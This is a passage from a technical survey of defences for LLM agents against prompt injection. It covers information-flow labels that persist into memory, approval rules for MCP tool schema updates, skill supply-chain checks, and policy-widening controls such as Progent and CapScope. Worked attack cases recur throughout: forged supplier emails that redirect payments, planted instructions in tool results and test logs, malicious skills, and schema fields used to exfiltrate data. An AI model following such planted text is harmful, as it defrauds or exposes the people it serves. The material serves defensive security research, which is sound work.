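| Basic, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss in three of the four settings. It made results worse in the travel tasks because GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1 model, the figure for those tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old. A 2026 successor to FIDES and a re-examination of the drawbacks of such systems are relevant to how to release data, which is discussed below.

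### One supplier note, from email to payment

A label that lasts only as long as a session won't protect an agent that remembers things. Suppose the accounts-payable assistant has a tool for updating the supplier register, and receives an email on 2 March claiming that supplier 17 has changed banks. What happens next depends on whether the harness keeps the email's label:

| Date | Event | Labels kept | Labels lost |
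|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The email arrives | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 2 March | The assistant saves a note of the new account number | Untrusted, like the email | Trusted, because the assistant wrote it |
| 16 March | The assistant condenses its notes on forty suppliers into one table | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 30 March | An invoice falls due; the assistant recalls the table and asks to update the register | The harness refuses and alerts the controller | The harness updates the register |
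| 30 March | The assistant asks to pay supplier 17 | The payment goes to the old account | The payment goes to the thief |

In the last column, every authority check passes because the new account is in the register by the time the assistant pays. The only problem is where the account number came from, and the harness discarded that information on 2 March.

Ouyang and Hou (2026) ran a similar test in *MemLineage*. In one session, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document and saved the summary. In a later session, it recalled only the summary and asked to send an email. A defence that checked digital signatures let the email through because the summary carried a valid signature from a trusted writer. MemLineage, which also records what each entry was derived from, traced the summary to the outside document and blocked the email. Ouyang and Hou say that FIDES would not have helped because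 it doesn't carry its labels into saved memories.

That test followed a script, and live models made the harmful call less often. GPT-5.3-Codex made it in 5 of 20 undefended trials and never with MemLineage, while GPT-5.2 never attempted it. With so few trials, the true rate for GPT-5.3-Codex under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

MemLineage doesn't assume that a new note depends equally on everything the agent had just read. It can give each link between an old entry $p$ and a new entry $c$ a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1, for example by asking another model how much $p$ influenced $c$. If $r$ runs from 0 for trusted data to 3 for data from outside, then

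$$r(c)=\max_{p}\ \mathbf{1}\big[w(p,c)>\tau\big]\cdot r(p).$$

A new memory entry gets the risk label of the riskiest entry that influenced it by more than a threshold $\tau$. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of summaries as long as each entry in the chain influences the next by more than $\tau$.

This condition can easily fail. In one scripted test, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would drop the label at the fifth summary. If no link passes the threshold, the entry is treated as trusted by default, so an attacker who fools the judging model can clear the label. A deployer can reverse this default or give every link a weight of 1. Either change is safer but labels more harmless notes as untrusted.

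Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, avoids the judgement. After each request, it stores every result as a value, a label and a short description of the value. When the user makes a new request, the planner sees the descriptions but not the values or labels. If the plan uses an old result, the system fetches the value and its label together. Any text that a quarantined model produces from the value inherits the label. The planner can therefore find "bank details for supplier 17, from an email of 2 March" without reading the email.

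To test this, Girrens and Wang split the tasks in AgentDojo into several requests, so that later ones depended on earlier results. With the label checks on, the agent retrieved a needed result from the store 89.9% of the time when it was there, and attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs. As they acknowledge, the low attack rate isn't strong evidence about memory, because the benchmark's attacks mostly target the current task. Attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time even in a version that had no label checks and showed stored values to the planner.

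Some designs tell the model that recalled notes are data. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes such notes as "non-executable", so that they cannot serve as instructions. This label may help, but the model can still follow the text it reads, just as GPT-5.4 sometimes followed irrelevant memories it had been told to ignore. The harness's refusal at the sink is the part that can hold under attack.

### Why labels accumulate

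On 16 March the assistant condensed forty notes into a table, and one of the notes came from a forged email. Under the combination rule the whole table is untrusted, including the entries for the thirty-nine honest suppliers. If one of the notes was confidential, the table is confidential too. Because confidentiality only rises and integrity only falls, an agent that works long enough ends up barred from acting on its context or sending anything from it. *AgentKernel* observes that a single combined label for a session would make most of the agent's memory unusable.

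Invoices are particularly difficult because they all come from outside. The assistant has to take the amount from the invoice, but a strict rule forbids untrusted data from setting the amount of a payment. In Girrens and Wang's single-request tests, switching on the label checks lowered the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Over half of the runs stopped because a plan failed the checks, typically by passing one tool's output to another tool that accepts only more trusted data.

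The company gained little from the label checks in that benchmark. Fixing the plan in advance had already limited successful attacks to 4 in 949, and the checks stopped those four. All four were in banking, where a single successful attack could be expensive, so the company might still want the checks on its payment tool. It would have less reason to apply them as strictly to its other tools.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison exaggerates how much labels hinder agents. Studies of CaMeL and FIDES reported losses of up to 30% in task completion, but they compared a defended agent that couldn't ask a person for help with an undefended one that could act without approval. In practice, companies make undefended agents ask a person before each important action, and agents with labels need fewer of these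 approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent without labels needed 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, the same agent with label checks needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8, at similar completion rates.

### Getting permissions back

A person can raise the trust level of one item, which is called endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues built this into PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES in which the model also knows the policies and plans around them. In their example, a user whose email contains ten to-do items can endorse the email once instead of approving each action the agent takes. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 interventions, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

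These figures assume that the person always decides correctly. If someone endorses an email without noticing a planted instruction, that instruction becomes trusted too, and the harness will no longer stop the agent from following it. It would be safer for the controller to phone the supplier on a known number and then endorse only the account number.

Declassification, or marking data as less sensitive, is riskier still. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of PRUDENTIA because whether private information may be shared depends so much on the situation, and they have the person approve each call instead. ChainCaps allows a release, but only once, for one request and the particular data behind it. Approval to send a salary summary to the auditors would not cover a second email, or the same email to someone else. This limits the harm from a mistake but interrupts people more often, and people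 who get too many requests start approving them without reading.

Sometimes the harness can avoid asking a person. MemLineage can replace an untrusted account number in a payment request with one from a trusted bill and let the payment proceed. On six banking cases, this blocked every attack and completed five of the tasks, compared with four when the harness refused the request instead. The trusted bills came from the benchmark's answer key, so a company would need its own reliable source.

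Separate contexts stop labels from accumulating. AgentKernel labels each memory item individually, and ChainCaps can reset the context's budget between tasks. This reset cut false alarms on difficult harmless tasks from 45% to 20%, but it is safe only if the harness also clears the model's prompt. Separate contexts also keep the agent from noticing connections between them. If it handles each supplier in a fresh context, it won't see that two suppliers have given the same bank account, and comparing them in one context combines their labels again.

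Typed extraction lets a small amount of untrusted information through. In FIDES, a quarantined model can read an email and return only "yes" or "no" when asked whether it requests a meeting. A planted instruction doesn't fit into one bit, so a policy may let the planner act on the answer. The agent loses everything else in the email. The answer can also be wrong, and one false "yes" to "has the controller approved this invoice?" is enough for a theft. A series of answers can also carry more information, and 27 of them are enough for an eight-digit account number. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested on AgentDojo, so those results don't show how well it works.

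*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests a more permissive approach, in which soft labels estimate how much information an output carries about each input. This could keep thirty-nine honest suppliers' entries usable after the sixteenth of March. But a harness that acts on an estimate no longer provides a guarantee, and the attacker would have a reason to make the estimate wrong.

### What label tracking can't see

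A label records where data came from, not whether it is true. If an employee types the wrong account number into the register, the number is still labeled trusted and the payment goes to the wrong account. Kolluri and colleagues make the same point about models, which can misread a task even when all their data is trustworthy.

Information can also escape through what the agent decides to do. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier only when a confidential credit check has come back poor. The email may contain nothing secret, but a supplier who knows the practice learns the result from receiving it. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger rule as too restrictive, because it would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret. SPA covers such decisions when they appear in its plan, by treating any step that depends on confidential data as confidential.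 This is one reason it rejects so many plans.

The harness also can't track data after it reaches a permitted destination. If the controller allows supplier data to go to the accounting system, the harness can enforce that limit even as the agent summarizes the data and gains new skills. But it can't detect whether the company that runs the accounting system then copies the data to a contractor, or whether a colleague allowed to read a report forwards it to a friend. If the payment tool's server sends copies elsewhere without asking the agent to fill in a web address, the harness records only one permitted payment. The controller therefore has to decide what a recipient may do with the data before approving it as a destination, and rely on contracts and audits to find out whether the recipient complies.

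## What should happen when an approved tool changes?

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument called "shell", which accepts any text and selects the program that interprets the command. Every call that had worked before still worked, so the change would normally count as backward compatible. But a user who had allowed certain commands after checking what they do in one shell had not checked what the same text does in another, so the approval now covered more than the user had agreed to.

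The payment tool's new field is a change of the same kind. It names a web address that receives a copy of each payment record, and label checks miss it until somebody lists the field as a sink. Servers often release new versions every few days, so having the controller re-approve every tool after every change would mean frequent approvals. *SchemaCaps* proposes a test for which changes need a new approval.

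### Compatible updates can still widen an approval

Write $[S]$ for the set of calls that a tool schema $S$ accepts. A new schema $S'$ is backward compatible if

$$[S] \subseteq [S'].$$

This protects programs that already use the tool. To protect the person who approved it, the inclusion has to run the other way, at least for the arguments that matter. Let $K$ be those arguments, and let $\pi_K[S]$ be all the combinations of values they can take in accepted calls. The update is non-amplifying if

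$$\pi_K[S'] \subseteq \pi_K[S].$$

An update can pass one test and fail the other. If an optional field becomes required, some old calls stop working, but the agent gains no power. The "shell" argument broke no old calls but gave the agent a new choice. A new required field for a destination address fails both tests.

The arguments that matter are those that carry authority, meaning their values can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how the action runs. Examples include a web address or a target project, but not a search filter or a page number. An argument's name doesn't reliably show whether it carries authority. When the researchers tried a program that looked for suggestive field names, a quarter of the arguments it flagged were harmless, and it missed at least 40% of those that carried authority, including one called "saveScript".

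SchemaCaps therefore lets the company keep its own list of harmless arguments and treats all others as carrying authority. Without a list, it treats every argument as carrying authority. The server cannot affect this classification, so its owner gains nothing by giving a dangerous field an innocent name.

The comparison also has to cover arguments that the agent leaves out. SchemaCaps gives each argument an effective value, which is the value in the call, or else the schema's declared default, or else $\bot$, meaning that the server decides. Before the update, the effective value of the payment tool's copy address was always $\bot$, assuming the schema rejected undeclared fields. Afterwards it can be $\bot$ or any web address, so the update amplifies.

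### When an update can pass without a question

In SchemaCaps, the client, which is the part of the harness that talks to the server, goes through these checks when a tool's definition changes:

1. If the server's identity has changed, suspend the tool.
2. If the company's list now marks as harmless an argument that used to count as carrying authority, suspend it.
3. If the server has dropped a hint that the tool only reads data, or added one that it is destructive or reaches outside systems, suspend it.
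4. If only the description or title has changed, keep the approval.
5. If the old schema contains conditions that relate arguments to each other, or refers to a part the client can't find, suspend the tool.
6. Suspend it if a schema that rejected undeclared fields gains a field or starts accepting undeclared ones. Do the same if a field becomes optional, newly accepts an empty value or gets a different default, or if a field that was required or had a default disappears.
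7. For each remaining argument, suspend the tool unless the client can establish that the old schema already allowed every value the new one allows.
8. Otherwise, move the approval to the new schema and sign a record of the decision.

Checks 6 and 7 skip arguments on the company's harmless list. The hints in check 3 matter because clients may use them to decide when to ask the user. For example, a client might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server but ask for confirmation before running a destructive one (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

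Check 5 exists because comparing arguments one at a time can miss a change in their combinations. Suppose the payment tool requires at least one of an invoice number and an account number. If an update lets the agent leave out both, neither argument has gained a new value, but the server can now choose whom to pay. SchemaCaps doesn't analyze such conditions and suspends the tool instead.

The payment tool's update reaches check 6 and fails because the copy address is new. The client then hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it until the controller approves the new version, tightens the policy or rejects the update. Meanwhile, the assistant can't prepare any payments. The controller's best choice is probably to allow the update with a policy that the copy address must stay empty, which restores the tool as it was.

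A harness could often do this without asking the controller. After a compatible update, every call under the old schema still works, so the harness could keep showing the model the old schema and reject calls that use the new field. The controller would need to decide only when somebody wanted to use that field. This approach fails if the update adds or changes a default, because the same call would then run with a different value. If the copy address had a default, for example, every payment would send a copy even though the assistant never filled in the field.

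The example has a more serious gap. JSON Schema, the language in which tools describe their arguments, accepts undeclared fields unless the schema forbids them. If the controller approved a payment tool that accepted undeclared fields, the assistant was already allowed to send one with the new field's name. An update that declares that field allows nothing the old schema rejected, so it passes without alerting the controller. The controller should have the harness reject undeclared fields from the first approval.

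### Why small updates can't add up

Let $P$ be the company's policy on effective values, and let $\text{Auth}(S,P)$ be the calls that both the schema and the policy allow. Suppose the client silently accepts a series of updates $S_0 \to S_1 \to \dots \to S_n$ and nobody changes which arguments count as carrying authority. SchemaCaps proves that

$$\pi_K\,\text{Auth}(S_n,P) \subseteq \pi_K\,\text{Auth}(S_0,P).$$

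A silent update never allows a combination of values that the previous schema rejected, so after any number of silent updates, the schema still rejects every combination that the first one rejected. The policy can only remove calls. This argument is the same kind of induction as the proof about grants, with schema updates as the permitted changes.

The result matters because a dishonest supplier could spread a change over two releases. The first makes the payment tool accept undeclared fields, and the second declares the copy address. Someone who compared the second release only with the first would find nothing new. The client stops this at the first release and keeps comparing later releases with the schema the controller approved.

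The researchers checked the proposition with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof holds only if the client compared the schemas correctly at each step, and nobody has proved that the comparison software is correct. No program can make this comparison correctly for all schemas. The researchers started from an existing library that gave a wrong "yes" on 4 of 17 probes, then corrected the known fault and added a random search for counterexamples.

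They also generated 600 schema changes simple enough that the right answer could be found by listing every case. The peer-reviewed version of the rule silently accepted 27 of the 330 changes that widened something. Of these 27, 24 removed a field that had been required or had a default. For example, the payment tool might require the name of the account to pay from and accept only the company's operating account. If an update removes that field, the server chooses the account. An earlier automated check on real tools couldn't have revealed the fault because it missed the same kind of change.

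The corrected rule accepted none of the 330, and none of 333 in a second set from the same generator. This is good evidence that those faults are gone. The generator omitted several features of real schemas, such as limits on text length, so the tests don't cover those.

### How often do real tools widen?

SchemaCaps reports a pilot on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The researchers took the official reference servers and some of the most downloaded third-party ones, with at most 20 releases of each. They compared successive releases and found 1,197 cases where a tool's input schema changed. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened at least one argument or accepted new undeclared fields.

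Most of those 412 probably made little difference to security, but at least 76 added or widened an argument that carries authority. That count comes from two researchers who labelled the arguments separately and a third who settled their disagreements. The labels are partly a matter of judgement, and all three researchers also co-wrote the paper.

The dangerous changes were also concentrated, with two servers accounting for 62 of the 84 compatible changes flagged by the program that searched field names. One was a mobile-automation server that added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools, and the other added a regional web address to 15 tools. None of the 84 came from the official servers. The pilot shows that compatible updates do widen authority in popular servers, but it doesn't establish how often this happens across MCP servers in general.

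The pilot also counted how often each rule would ask a user to approve an existing tool again:

| When the client asks again | Questions | What it accepts silently |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | Nothing visible in the definition |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | New descriptions |
| The SchemaCaps rule, with no list of harmless arguments | 645 | New descriptions, and changes that only narrow |
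| Any change that may break old calls | 617 | All 412 compatible widenings |

The first two rules are forms of pinning, in which the client stores what the user approved and prompts them again whenever that changes. Under all four rules, the client would also prompt the user about 907 new tools. The last two rows have similar totals but cover largely different changes. A broken call affects the developer, who will usually notice it, whereas a wider approval affects the controller, who may not.

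The 645 questions across 39 servers over 21 months average less than one per server per month, though busy servers would produce more without the limit of 20 releases. Questions can also arrive in bulk, as when one server changes 37 tools, so a client should combine questions with the same cause. The pilot didn't measure how many of the 645 questions a real user would consider unnecessary.

A simpler rule is for the client to ask whenever the new schema accepts any call that the old one refused. This does almost as well in the pilot, where the client asks 693 questions and silently accepts only 7 of the changes that SchemaCaps identifies as widening. The rule misses changes to effective values, such as a removed default. It also still needs the software that compares schemas, so it saves less work than it seems to.

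To test whether the rule blocks attacks, the researchers set up a tool for sending reports, widened its list of permitted recipients, and planted an instruction to forward the reports to an outsider. The report went out under the compatibility rule, but pinning and SchemaCaps blocked it. The researchers used a script in place of a language model, and the script always obeyed the planted instruction. The test therefore shows that the client refuses the call, but not how often a real model would attempt it.

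### What current products do

None of the eight MCP products that the SchemaCaps researchers surveyed was known to ask for a new approval when a tool's schema widened, as of 30 September 2026. They tested four with a server that changed a file-reading tool in the middle of a session. The server removed a restriction on which files the tool could read and added a web address to send data to, but kept the tool's name and description. For the others they relied on source code or documentation:

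| Product | Evidence | What happens when the schema widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP developer kit for TypeScript | Test and source code | The widened call goes through; the application hears of the change only if its developer wrote code for that |
| MCP developer kit for Python | Test and source code | The same |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test and source code | Silent by default; an optional check reports any change |
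| VS Code, agent mode | Source code | The approval stays valid because it depends on the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | The tool list refreshes; permission rules match names |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| Cursor | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Test and source code | No warning, because it compares only descriptions |

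Three of these products are kits for building other software, and a company that uses one can add its own check. The evidence about finished applications is therefore weaker than "none of eight" suggests, since it comes from the source code of one and the documentation of another. The scanner has since got worse, because version 0.4.6 removed even the comparison of descriptions.

The changelog for the protocol's latest revision, dated 28 July 2026, still lists no requirement to ask the user to approve a tool again when it changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients now have to opt in to notices that the tool list has changed. The server also sets how long a client may reuse its stored copy of each list. A client that compares schemas only when it fetches a new list could therefore learn of a change some time after the server made it.

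The revision may also increase the number of questions because it allows input schemas to contain alternatives and conditions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These features can make a change undecidable for SchemaCaps, which then suspends the tool. Only 20 changes in the pilot were undecidable, but most of the pilot took place before the revision.

### Signed definitions and approved servers

A supplier can also sign each version of a tool's definition, which *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes as an extension to MCP. The signature covers the tool's name, description, schema, version number and required permissions, and the client checks it before showing the tool to the model. The client also stores a digest of what the user approved. If a new version arrives, or the content changes under an old version number, the client asks the user for approval again.

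The signature prevents an impostor from offering a fake payment tool under the real supplier's name. But it shows only who wrote the new definition, and the real supplier can sign a harmful one, so the controller still has to judge each version. Since any change to a definition requires a new version, ETDI would require approval about as often as pinning the whole definition would, or more often if suppliers also issue new versions without changing anything the client can see.

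*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes attested admission, a method for controlling which servers an agent may use. A server publishes a signed statement of how sensitive the data it handles may be. The harness checks the signature against a list of trusted signers that nobody can change while the harness is running. It also keeps a list of approved tools for each server and refuses every other tool before sending anything over the network. In one test, a language model invented 27,025 misleading tool names. The harness refused them all, as expected, because it accepts only exact matches.

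The list of approved tools handles new tools well, such as the 907 in the pilot. It doesn't catch a new argument in an approved tool, such as the payment tool, because the tool's name stays the same. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor, which can use the server's verified identity to find the right earlier schema. SchemaCaps could serve as that monitor. It would benefit from the stronger identity check, because its prototype recognises a server by its start command and reported name, which works only for servers on the user's own machine. For now, few companies could combine the two, because public servers don't publish these signed statements. To connect an agent to Gmail, Metere had to use a locally signed component instead.

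Web browsers have long had a rule similar to the one in SchemaCaps. If an update to a browser extension adds a permission, the browser disables the extension until the user agrees. This shows that ordinary software can apply such a rule to very large numbers of users. But the browser also enforces permissions, so an extension without permission to read a website can't read it, whatever its code contains. An MCP schema only describes what the agent may send to the server, and the server can then do anything its own access allows.

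### Updates to skills

A skill has no schema to compare. A new version of the credit-note skill may contain different instructions, code or other skills that it depends on, and any of these could be malicious. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that a security firm found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 listed in OpenClaw's marketplace in early 2026, nearly all from one campaign. A scan of 98,380 skills on several platforms confirmed only 157 as malicious, so the risk varies greatly with the source and the date.

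Bhardwaj's program, SkillFortify, estimates what a skill needs from its contents. It considers eight kinds of resource, such as files, the network and the command line, and four levels of access: none, read, write and administer. A web address in the package implies reading from the network, for example, and a shell command implies writing through the command line. Let $\text{Cap}_I(s)$ be the access levels inferred for skill $s$, and $\text{Cap}_D(s)$ those its author declares. The skill passes if, for every resource,

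$$\text{Cap}_I(s) \sqsubseteq \text{Cap}_D(s),$$

which means that no inferred level is higher than the declared one.

The company also sets the access it will allow, and the installer rejects any version that needs more. The installer records the chosen versions in a lockfile with a digest of each package, so it can detect a package that someone has altered without changing the version number. Suppose the credit-note skill used to read files and its new version also posts data to a website. If the company doesn't allow skills to write to the network, the installer looks for an older version that stays within the allowed access.

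SkillFortify compares an update with a fixed limit, while SchemaCaps compares it with what the user approved. If the company already allows skills to post data to websites, an update that starts doing so passes SkillFortify's check, and no one is asked to approve the change. A company could add the stricter comparison by storing the inferred access of each approved version and asking for approval whenever an update increases it.

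Bhardwaj proves that a skill which passes can't exceed its declared access, but only for the kinds of behaviour the analysis models. The analysis can miss code that assembles a web address while running, and the sandbox meant to catch this has been designed but not built. On a benchmark of 540 skills, half of them malicious, the program SkillFortify raised no false alarms, and its reported scores imply that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones. It would probably catch a smaller share of new attacks, because the benchmark and its catalogue of dangerous patterns are partly based on the same known campaigns. An additional analysis of how information flows through a skill caught nothing that the pattern search had missed.

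A harmful update may also need no new access. If one sentence in the credit-note skill changes from "use the account in the register" to "use the account on the invoice", the skill reads the same files and calls the same tools. Only somebody who reads the new text would notice, so pinning suits skills better than tools. The company holds its own copy of a skill, which stays the same until someone replaces it, unless the skill downloads material when it runs. Comparing the old and new text is manageable if the company uses few skills and rarely updates them. If the reviewer misses the changed sentence, the check on the supplier register still applies.

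### Different behaviour behind the same schema

None of these rules detects a code change that leaves the tool's definition unchanged. The SchemaCaps experiments included such a change, and even pinning did not stop it. ETDI can include a digest of the technical description of the service behind the tool, but that digest stays the same if only the code changes.

The schema rule can't stop the payment company from stealing supplier data, because the company could copy the records on its own server without adding a field. The rule mainly protects against outsiders who exploit an honest tool supplier's new feature, such as a fraudster whose forged invoice tells the assistant to fill in the copy address. That protection is worth having because most widenings are probably ordinary product development, but it is no reason to trust the tool supplier.

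The company can limit the damage from a hidden change by confining the tool. If it runs the payment server on its own machines, it can restrict which files the server may open and which addresses it may contact. A server that can reach only the bank can't send records to anyone else, even after an update, though it could still pay the wrong amount. If the server's supplier runs it, the company can't confine it but can limit the credentials it hands over. For example, a bank credential that covers only payments to suppliers in the register sets a limit that a change to the tool can't remove.

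Attestation could reveal some hidden changes. With suitable hardware, a server can provide a signed digest of the program it has loaded, and the client can compare it with the digest of the version that the controller approved. ETDI signs the tool's definition, and Metere's design certifies the server's identity and clearance, but neither attests to the loaded program. SchemaCaps lists attestation of behaviour as an open problem.

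A digest of the code would show that the program had changed, but not whether the change mattered. The 45 packages the pilot sampled from published 1,856 releases in 21 months, and nearly every release would have a new digest. Somebody would have to review the code each time or accept the supplier's word. The same program can also behave differently after its operator edits a setting or a database. A company might reasonably pay to review every release of a tool that moves money, but it could hardly do so for every tool its agents use.

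## When must permissions change, and who may change them?

A storm damages the company's warehouse roof, and a roofer new to the company repairs it and sends an invoice. The accounts-payable assistant can't pay because the roofer isn't in the supplier register. The limit works as the controller intended, but the company still owes the money. Somebody has to be able to change the assistant's permissions, but a thief with a forged invoice would ask for the same change.

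### Where a fixed policy fails

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent doing open-ended work can't rely on a plan and permissions written entirely in advance. In one example, a user asks for last week's sales from a billing system. The agent calls the web address in its plan, but the call fails because the system's owner has moved it to a new address. If the agent can't change its plan, it can only repeat the failed call. The plan could include a branch for this error, but nobody can list every error beforehand, and an attacker who controls the server's reply might choose which branch the agent takes.

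This agent can switch to the new address without a new permission if its policy covers the whole billing service. If the policy names only the old address, somebody has to widen it.

The debugging example makes a stronger case for changing permissions. A developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The agent is allowed to read the source code and run tests, but the crash happens only on the live system, and the evidence is in a log file outside the folders it can read. After reading the log, it may need other files that nobody could have named at the start. The developer could grant access to every file in advance, but an attacker who misled the agent would then have that access too.

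Xiang and colleagues also criticise a payment rule from CaMeL, the design that fixes its plan before reading outside data. The rule allows a transfer only if the recipient's details come from the user and the recipient may see everything in the payment request. This is too strict when a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the account number is in the invoice. The rule is also too lax, because it doesn't check where the amount came from. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent may look up the price on the web, where a planted instruction can inflate it. This second example is weaker evidence for changing policies during a task, since a fixed rule about the amount would also stop the attack, though it would block honest price look-ups.

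If the contents of a log file can justify giving an agent a new permission, outside text is influencing the policy, and an attacker can write such text. For Xiang and colleagues, the central research problem is how to tell honest updates from malicious ones.

Benchmarks are a weak test of how well defences handle this problem. Xiang and colleagues, citing a count from a later benchmark, report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, so a defence that never changed either could still complete 94% of the tasks. The attacks are also fixed in advance, and most try to make the agent do something quite unlike the user's task, whereas a thief might change the amount of a payment the user requested from $100 to $1,000.

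Xiang and colleagues limit their argument to general-purpose agents and leave out those with a predefined workflow. The accounts-payable assistant is closer to an agent with a predefined workflow, so its permissions should need to change less often than a debugging agent's.

### Narrowing without approval, widening with it

Mistakenly removing one of the assistant's permissions makes a supplier's payment late, but mistakenly granting one may mean the money is lost. The harness can therefore let even an unreliable component narrow the policy, but only a party that the agent can't impersonate should be able to widen it.

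In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) apply this asymmetry to add-ons in their agent runtime. Before a tool call runs, an add-on may refuse it, require confirmation when the call would otherwise go ahead, or add restrictions, but it may not approve a call that the runtime would refuse. Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, and their published procedure by default allows a valid call that matches no rule, unless the tool's own settings require confirmation. A company that wants every widening of permissions approved should make refusal the default.

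Whether the agent can impersonate the approver depends on how the approval reaches the harness. An email saying that the controller agrees doesn't prove it, because anyone can send email to the mailbox, and neither does the assistant's own report of a "yes". The controller could approve on a page that requires a separate login, or sign the change, as Qin and colleagues require. The login doesn't prevent impersonation if the assistant can operate a browser in which the controller is already logged in.

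Automatic narrowing can also cause harm. A forged warning that a supplier is fraudulent might cause a model to remove the permission to pay that supplier. The supplier would go unpaid, though no money would be stolen, and restoring the permission would count as a widening. An attacker could use this to disrupt the company or to flood the controller with requests to restore permissions. The harness should also send its alerts itself, so that narrowing the model's permissions cannot stop them.

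### How Progent sorts changes to a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this asymmetry automatically. Its policies are lists of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "send Slack messages only to alice", and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data, and proposes changes as tool results arrive.

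Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A proposed policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

and otherwise it is an expansion. To compare the policies, Progent translates them into logical formulas and passes these to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that $P'$ would allow and $P$ would refuse. If there are none, the new policy takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval.

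Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting messages, which is an expansion. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model limits messages to that name, which is a narrowing. One of the recent emails then contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver identifies another expansion. Between approvals, the policies satisfy

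$$A(P^{(0)}) \supseteq A(P^{(1)}) \supseteq A(P^{(2)}) \supseteq \dots,$$

which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

Other papers give conflicting accounts of how Progent handles updates. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may lead Progent to relax its constraints. Xiang and colleagues say that its updates are not security-aware, because the model that writes them reads unrestricted outside text. But Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, say that expanding permissions requires approval. The current version of *Progent* supports Bouras and colleagues, since the model can propose an expansion but can't approve one. Xiang and colleagues cite the paper under an earlier title, so they may have read an older version.

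The critics are still right that an attacker can influence the proposed policy. The model that decides whether an update might be needed doesn't receive the tool's result, but the prompt used to produce the new policy includes that result. Security then depends on the approver, which a deployer can set to approve everything.

Shi and colleagues chose that setting for their main experiments, to represent a careless user. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent lowered the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent remained about as useful on both benchmarks. These results aren't evidence for monotonic confinement, because the setting allowed every expansion. Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which reduced the rate to 2.5% without any updates.

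Attacks succeeded less often when Progent rejected every expansion of permissions than when it approved every one. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. But Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer would reject malicious addresses and never allow unrestricted money transfers, so the result shows only what a careful reviewer could achieve.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions, so a reviewer who had to approve each expansion would have little work. But few of the benchmark's tasks need new permissions, and a debugging agent would probably request them more often.

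Progent also lets an organisation write permanent rules that updates can't override. Its algorithm passes any call that matches no permanent rule to the task's own policy, which may allow it. The agent's allowed calls can therefore go beyond those that the permanent policy allows, although Shi and colleagues claim they can't. If the controller writes only "allow payments to accounts in the register", a later policy could allow other payments too. An explicit prohibition is final, so the controller should write "forbid payments to accounts outside the register", and would then have to change that rule to pay the roofer.

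### One way for authority to enter

When sub-agents share a policy, a permission that one of them needs is available to all. CapScope, a harness for coding agents by Bouras and colleagues, gives each sub-agent its own permissions. In their example, an agent has to fix failing login tests, and one sub-agent runs the tests while another edits the code. An attacker has planted a notice in the test output that the project's signing key has changed, along with a new key that the attacker controls. A shared policy has to allow edits to the source code, so the sub-agent running the tests could install the attacker's key. In CapScope, that sub-agent has no permission to edit anything.

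The agent can gain new permissions only through a step called minting. Before the agent opens any file, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and uses it to set an upper limit on the agent's permissions for the session. Text that the agent reads later can't change this limit, and the next session starts with a new one.

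The ceiling is a set $D$ of capabilities. Each capability combines an effect, such as writing, with a scope, such as a folder. If an agent requests the set $C'$ for a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives

$$\{c' \in C' \mid \exists c \in D : c' \preceq c\},$$

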